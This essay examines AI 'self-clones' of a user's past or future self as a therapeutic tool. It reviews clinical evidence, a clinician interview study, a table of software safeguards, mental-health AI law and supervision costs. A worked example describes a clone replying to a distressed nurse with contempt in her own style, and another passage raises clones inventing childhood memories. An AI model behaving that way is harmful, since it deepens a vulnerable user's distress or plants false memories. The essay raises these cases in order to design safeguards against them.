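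Chairwork over a video call is the closest clinical practice to using a program at home. One set of guidelines for it came from an email survey of 41 experts, according to *Tele-psychotherapy during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The evidence for role-play itself is also often weak, since most of the studies in the systematic review *Role-playing interventions in adult psychotherapy* were non-randomised and had no control group.

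A stop button costs almost nothing to add, so weak evidence is a poor reason to leave it out. Weak evidence matters more for expensive safeguards, such as having a clinician present.

### The dispute over parts and suggested memories

Some clinicians think giving names and voices to parts of the self can make vulnerable clients feel more divided, or encourage them to invent memories that explain the parts. The International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation publishes guidelines for treating people who experience themselves as having several identities. The guidelines warn therapists against suggesting that patients create more identities and against naming identities that have no names.

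In 2011 and 2012, former patients sued a Missouri eating-disorder centre that used Internal Family Systems, alleging that its therapists had led them to believe in abuse that never happened. The cases ended without a trial, so they don't establish what happened, and they don't show how common such problems are.

Research on memory makes the worry plausible. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a false account of getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and about a quarter came to remember it at least partly. In a 2019 survey of 2,326 Americans by Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast, people whose therapists had raised the possibility of repressed abuse were 20 times as likely as other clients to report recovering memories of abuse in therapy. Some of that difference may arise because therapists raise the subject with clients who already suspect abuse.

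Defenders of parts-based work can reply that many clients feel divided before therapy starts. Someone who hears a threatening voice has to live with it whether or not a therapist talks to it. Indramohan and colleagues cite studies in which Voice Dialogue reduced distress in people diagnosed with psychosis or anorexia.

I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because talking to a part is different from asking it for evidence. Nadia can say she feels about twelve years old without her therapist asking what somebody did to her at twelve. *Psychological Interventions for Working with Trauma and Distressing Voices* notes that heard voices often seem linked to traumatic events but rarely repeat them exactly. This is a reason to take an interest in a voice without treating what it says as testimony.

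A self-clone of Nadia at twelve, built from her diaries, may answer a question about her childhood even if the diaries don't contain the answer. A clinician interviewed by Shirvani and colleagues warned that using a clone to confront trauma without supervision could uncover "repressed memories" before the client was ready. Many memory researchers doubt that people repress memories and later recover them accurately. The greater danger may be that the clone makes up an event and Nadia comes to remember it. A past-self persona should therefore refuse to describe events that its records don't mention.

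### What clinicians and prospective users advised

The 2026 interview study by Shirvani and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to adapt clinical judgement to self-clones. The researchers interviewed 16 mental-health professionals, who had an average of nine years' clinical experience, for about an hour each over Zoom. They recruited participants through their own networks, social media and university newsletters. All 16 were neutral or optimistic about chatbots for mental-health support, and only one had done research related to AI.

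The professionals saw a short presentation, which included Michelle Huang's diary chatbot, and then had to explain the idea back in their own words. The six prospective users, who were about 22 on average and had little experience of counselling, saw three mock-up conversations. One was the exchange about the silent manager. In another, a future self reassured someone nervous about moving abroad to study. In the third, a clone coached someone before a networking event.

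The researchers sorted the professionals' comments into more than 160 codes and then 27 broader categories. They then mostly fitted the users' comments into the same categories, and concluded that the users had added little. This is weak evidence that the two groups agree, because new ideas are easier to miss when they're sorted into categories based on another group's comments. The researchers did, however, adjust the categories when a comment fitted badly.

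The resulting design framework has three parts. The first covers which therapy the clone draws on and who will use it. The second covers design choices, such as the persona and how it talks, and the third covers safety and ethics.

Under the framework, designers should not aim for an exact copy. Such a copy could reproduce someone's fears and insecurities, and the professionals pointed out that people's ideas of their past selves are often skewed. They also said that a younger self who chats in fluent English will seem fake to someone who didn't speak English as a child, and that a relentlessly positive clone may feel dismissive to a user who is depressed.

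The framework therefore recommends choosing which traits to copy. This is reasonable, but it matters who chooses. A company that removes Nadia's anger because it looks unhealthy may remove something she needs to stand up to her critic. It would be better to let her see and change the list of traits.

The professionals disagreed about whether the clone should use a companionable "we" or speak as a separate person, and Shirvani and colleagues let the choice depend on the situation. Research on self-distancing gives some support for addressing the user as "you", at least when the user is upset. A more basic problem with "we" is that a clone that says "we're useless" is also insulting the user.

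They were also unsure how far a clone should challenge its user. One said that many people need to be "disturbed" by counselling to change, while another thought that pushing someone too hard or too soon could harm them. The prospective users wanted both comfort and challenge, and one wanted the clone to be comforting like a friend while nudging them in the right direction.

Both groups worried about negative loops. One professional described a client whose inner talk is already terrible and whose clone keeps confirming it, which could lead to a "depressive spiral". Their suggestions resemble the start and end of therapy. Before using the clone, the user would learn its limits and plan what to do if something went wrong. If a conversation became repetitive, the program would offer the user a way to step back and check their assumptions. Shirvani and colleagues also propose "soft landings",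 which help the user take something useful from the conversation and turn to other people if necessary. The framework doesn't specify how many repetitions make a loop, so a programmer would have to decide.

The professionals' last big disagreement was over whether people should use self-clones alone. They mentioned lower cost, immediate access and the freedom to discuss sensitive subjects without fear of judgement as advantages. But several wanted a clinician involved once a conversation went deep, because otherwise nobody would keep it in check. The clinician could read transcripts afterwards or guide the conversation as it happened. One professional suspected that what people expect their clone to say may differ from the kind of dialogue that leads to healing. If so, having a clinician read transcripts might keep users safe but not help them much.

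This advice is about scenarios rather than a working self-clone, and the clones in the mock-ups behaved well because the researchers had written their lines. Shirvani and colleagues rightly treat the findings as hypotheses.

### What software could do instead

Software can imitate the form of nearly every safeguard. The software equivalents below are proposals based on the practices above, except where the last column lists a test.

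| Safeguard | What it is for | Software equivalent | Evidence for the equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Keeps out people the exercise could harm | Questionnaire, with referral to a person | Self-clone trials have used screening, but none tested whether it prevents harm |
| Explanation and consent | Prevents false expectations | Short introduction and a check that the user understood | Untested; people can forget which ideas came from a chatbot even when they knew they were using one |
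| Stop signal | Lets the user escape | Button or phrase that closes the persona at once | Used in AVATAR therapy with a therapist watching; not tested alone |
| Demonstration | Reduces confusion and embarrassment | Sample conversation about an invented person | Untested |
| Pacing | Keeps emotion high but tolerable | Time limits, distress ratings, analysis of text, face or voice | Facial analysis can separate groups of people; nobody has shown that it can pace a session |
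| Interrupting or supplying words | Ends an attack or helps a stuck client | Filter on the clone's replies; optional lines to edit | Professionals liked a chatbot that asked questions; no trial of interruptions |
| Return to own chair | Separates the client from the part | New screen, name and colour, without "we" | Untested |
| De-roling | Restores the ordinary sense of self | User names differences between themselves and the clone | Untested, and weak evidence even with therapists |
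| Debriefing | Helps the user recover and learn | Questions from a plain assistant, or a call to a friend | Patients value it from therapists; untested from software |
| Follow-up | Catches delayed distress | Message the next day and an emergency contact | Untested with self-clones |
| Supervision | Catches mistakes | Clinicians read flagged or random transcripts | Staff reviewed messages in a trial of an ordinary therapy chatbot |

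Software is good at applying safeguards that follow a fixed rule. It gives the introduction every time, and it stops when the user presses the stop button if the programmer has made that button final. It is much less reliable for safeguards that depend on a therapist's judgment of how someone is coping.

Therapists worried about this when they moved online. In *Therapist Skepticism and Adaptation to Teletherapy Under Enforced Uptake*, one therapist feared that a client would leave their window of tolerance while the therapist was somewhere else and "powerless". Therapists adapted, for example by getting an emergency contact number in case a client suddenly disappeared from the call. But they could still see the client's face and phone somebody. If Nadia stops replying to a text program, it can't detect whether she is distressed or has just stepped away.

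Cameras and microphones would be of limited help. Vráblová and Halamová used software to compare the faces and voices of the 33 most assertive and 25 least assertive of 239 people as they answered their inner critic. The assertive group's faces showed more contempt and fear and less joy and surprise. Pitch and loudness didn't distinguish the groups. Both groups displayed a lot of "joy", which the software infers mainly from smiles and raised cheeks. A program that took a smile as a sign that Nadia was doing well could easily be wrong.

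A human could also share the work with a program. *Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy*, a review, mentions a study in which the therapist and the patient both interacted with a pre-programmed avatar. The program supplied the voice, which left the therapist free to watch the patient.

### A clone that repeats self-contempt

Suppose Nadia gives a patient the wrong dose, but the patient is fine. At one in the morning, she opens her mirror persona and writes, "I'm disgusting. I shouldn't be allowed near people." Her diaries contain many sentences like this. The persona replies, "We've always fooled people until they needed us."

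This may be an excellent imitation, but it is also an attack on her, in her own style, at a time when she has nobody else to talk to.

A therapist who heard Nadia say the same thing would first want to know whether she was safe. After that, the response would depend on the therapy. An emotion-focused therapist might start a two-chair dialogue, provided the two already had a secure relationship. A schema therapist might cut the critic off after a sentence or two and speak up for her. A Voice Dialogue facilitator might ask the critic what it was afraid would happen if it kept quiet. All three would watch how she reacted and change their approach if she went silent or started agreeing with everything the critic said.

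Software could catch some of this. A second program could check each message for contempt, including the clone's replies before Nadia saw them. The word "disgusting" would be easy to detect. The program could also detect that she had made the same accusation four times in ten minutes, or that it was one in the morning and she had worked a night shift the day before.

The clone's reply is harder to classify, because "We've always fooled people until they needed us" contains no insulting word. A language model would probably detect the contempt, but it might block something useful, such as Nadia's report of what her critic tells her. An exercise about the inner critic is supposed to include contempt, so the program has to identify which persona is speaking and whether Nadia is quoting a thought or agreeing with it.

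Once the program has detected the problem, it needs to do something better than delete the sentence. If the clone suddenly replies that she's a wonderful nurse, she may stop believing anything it writes. The program could instead close the mirror persona and continue as a plain assistant:

1. It says that the clone was repeating harsh things from her diaries, and that this isn't evidence about tonight.
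2. It asks directly whether she is thinking of hurting herself, and offers a crisis line and her emergency contact if she is or doesn't answer.
3. If she is safe, it asks what she would need to hear from someone who knew the whole story, and waits for her to write it.
4. It helps her plan the next few hours, including sleep and whom to speak to about the error.
5. It keeps the persona closed until the next day.

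A mirror persona should probably never express contempt for its user, even if this makes it less accurate. Users who want to confront their inner critic can choose a separate critic persona, with a warning and a limit of a few turns. This follows schema therapists, who give the Punitive Parent only a little time.

These steps would have prevented the worst of the exchange, but they leave out what a therapist might have noticed in Nadia's face or known from last month's session. Nobody has tested this sequence, and the third step could fail badly if she can't think of anything kind to say to herself at one in the morning.

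### Professional guidance and law

Professional bodies generally advise people not to use chatbots in place of a therapist. The American Psychological Association did so in a November 2025 health advisory that covered both wellness apps and general chatbots.

Several American states regulate the use of AI in mental-health care. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists there can use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent decisions about treatment or detect clients' emotions. Nevada has similar restrictions. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits how companies can advertise through them and sell users' data. Since January 2026, California has prohibited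 AI products from implying that they provide care from a licensed professional.

The Illinois law is meant to keep clinicians in charge, but it could discourage supervised use of self-clones. It exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company might be able to sell Nadia a clone for "self-reflection". But if her therapist assigned the same clone as homework and read the transcripts, the therapist might break the law, because the clone would be communicating with a client. Software that monitored for signs of overwhelming distress could also fall under the law's ban on detecting emotions. As far as I know, no court has settled these questions.

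Medical-device rules have a similar gap. In the US and Britain, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A clone that claims to treat depression faces much stricter rules than an identical one that claims to support well-being, so a company can avoid most of this scrutiny by changing its wording, even if its users are just as unwell. The US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any generative-AI device for mental health when its advisers discussed the subject in November 2025.

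### What it would cost to require a clinician

Requiring a clinician is the simplest way to provide a clinician's safeguards, but most people who might use a self-clone don't have one. Daniel Vigo and colleagues estimated in 2025, from surveys in 21 countries, that only about 7% of people with a mental or substance-use disorder received effective treatment. *A psychological intervention for engaging dialogically with auditory hallucinations (Talking With Voices)* describes poor access to psychological therapy as a longstanding problem for people who hear voices. Partly for this reason, Garety and colleagues designed the brief version of AVATAR therapy, which needs less specialised training.

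A clinician can also supervise without attending every conversation. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to the chatbot or a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more in the chatbot group, though a waiting list is a weak comparison. Staff reviewed the messages after users had received them, and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written. Therabot spoke as a chatbot rather than as the user, but the trial shows that this kind of supervision is practical on a small scale.

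On a larger scale, the staff time needed depends on how many transcripts people read. A hypothetical service has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are getting worse this week in a way that a clinician would act on. If clinicians spent 15 minutes on each user to find those 20, the reviews would take 250 hours a week, or about seven full-time jobs.

Now suppose software flags 80% of the users who are getting worse and 5% of everyone else. It flags 16 people who are getting worse and 49 who aren't. Reading those 65 transcripts takes about 16 hours, which one part-time clinician could manage. But the software misses four people who are getting worse, and nobody knows whether real software would do this well with self-clones. Clinicians would also need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate how many people the software was missing.

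Whether four missed people is acceptable depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. The service has made things worse if they would have seen a therapist, but it may have helped, even with imperfect safeguards, if they would have been alone or asked a general chatbot to answer as them. A strict rule for self-clones could push some people towards using a general chatbot this way, with no screening, no planned ending and no clinician reading the conversations.

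It therefore makes sense to require different safeguards for different exercises. A ten-minute chat with a future self about choosing a course probably needs a stop button, a clear ending and a way to reach help. A clone that plays an inner critic, or a younger self who lived through abuse, requires judgement that software hasn't yet shown, so I would want a clinician involved from the start. I would also want this for people with psychosis or severe dissociation. This would deny some people an exercise that might have helped them, but they would probably not lose much, because there is so little evidence that self-clones work better than ordinary chatbots.
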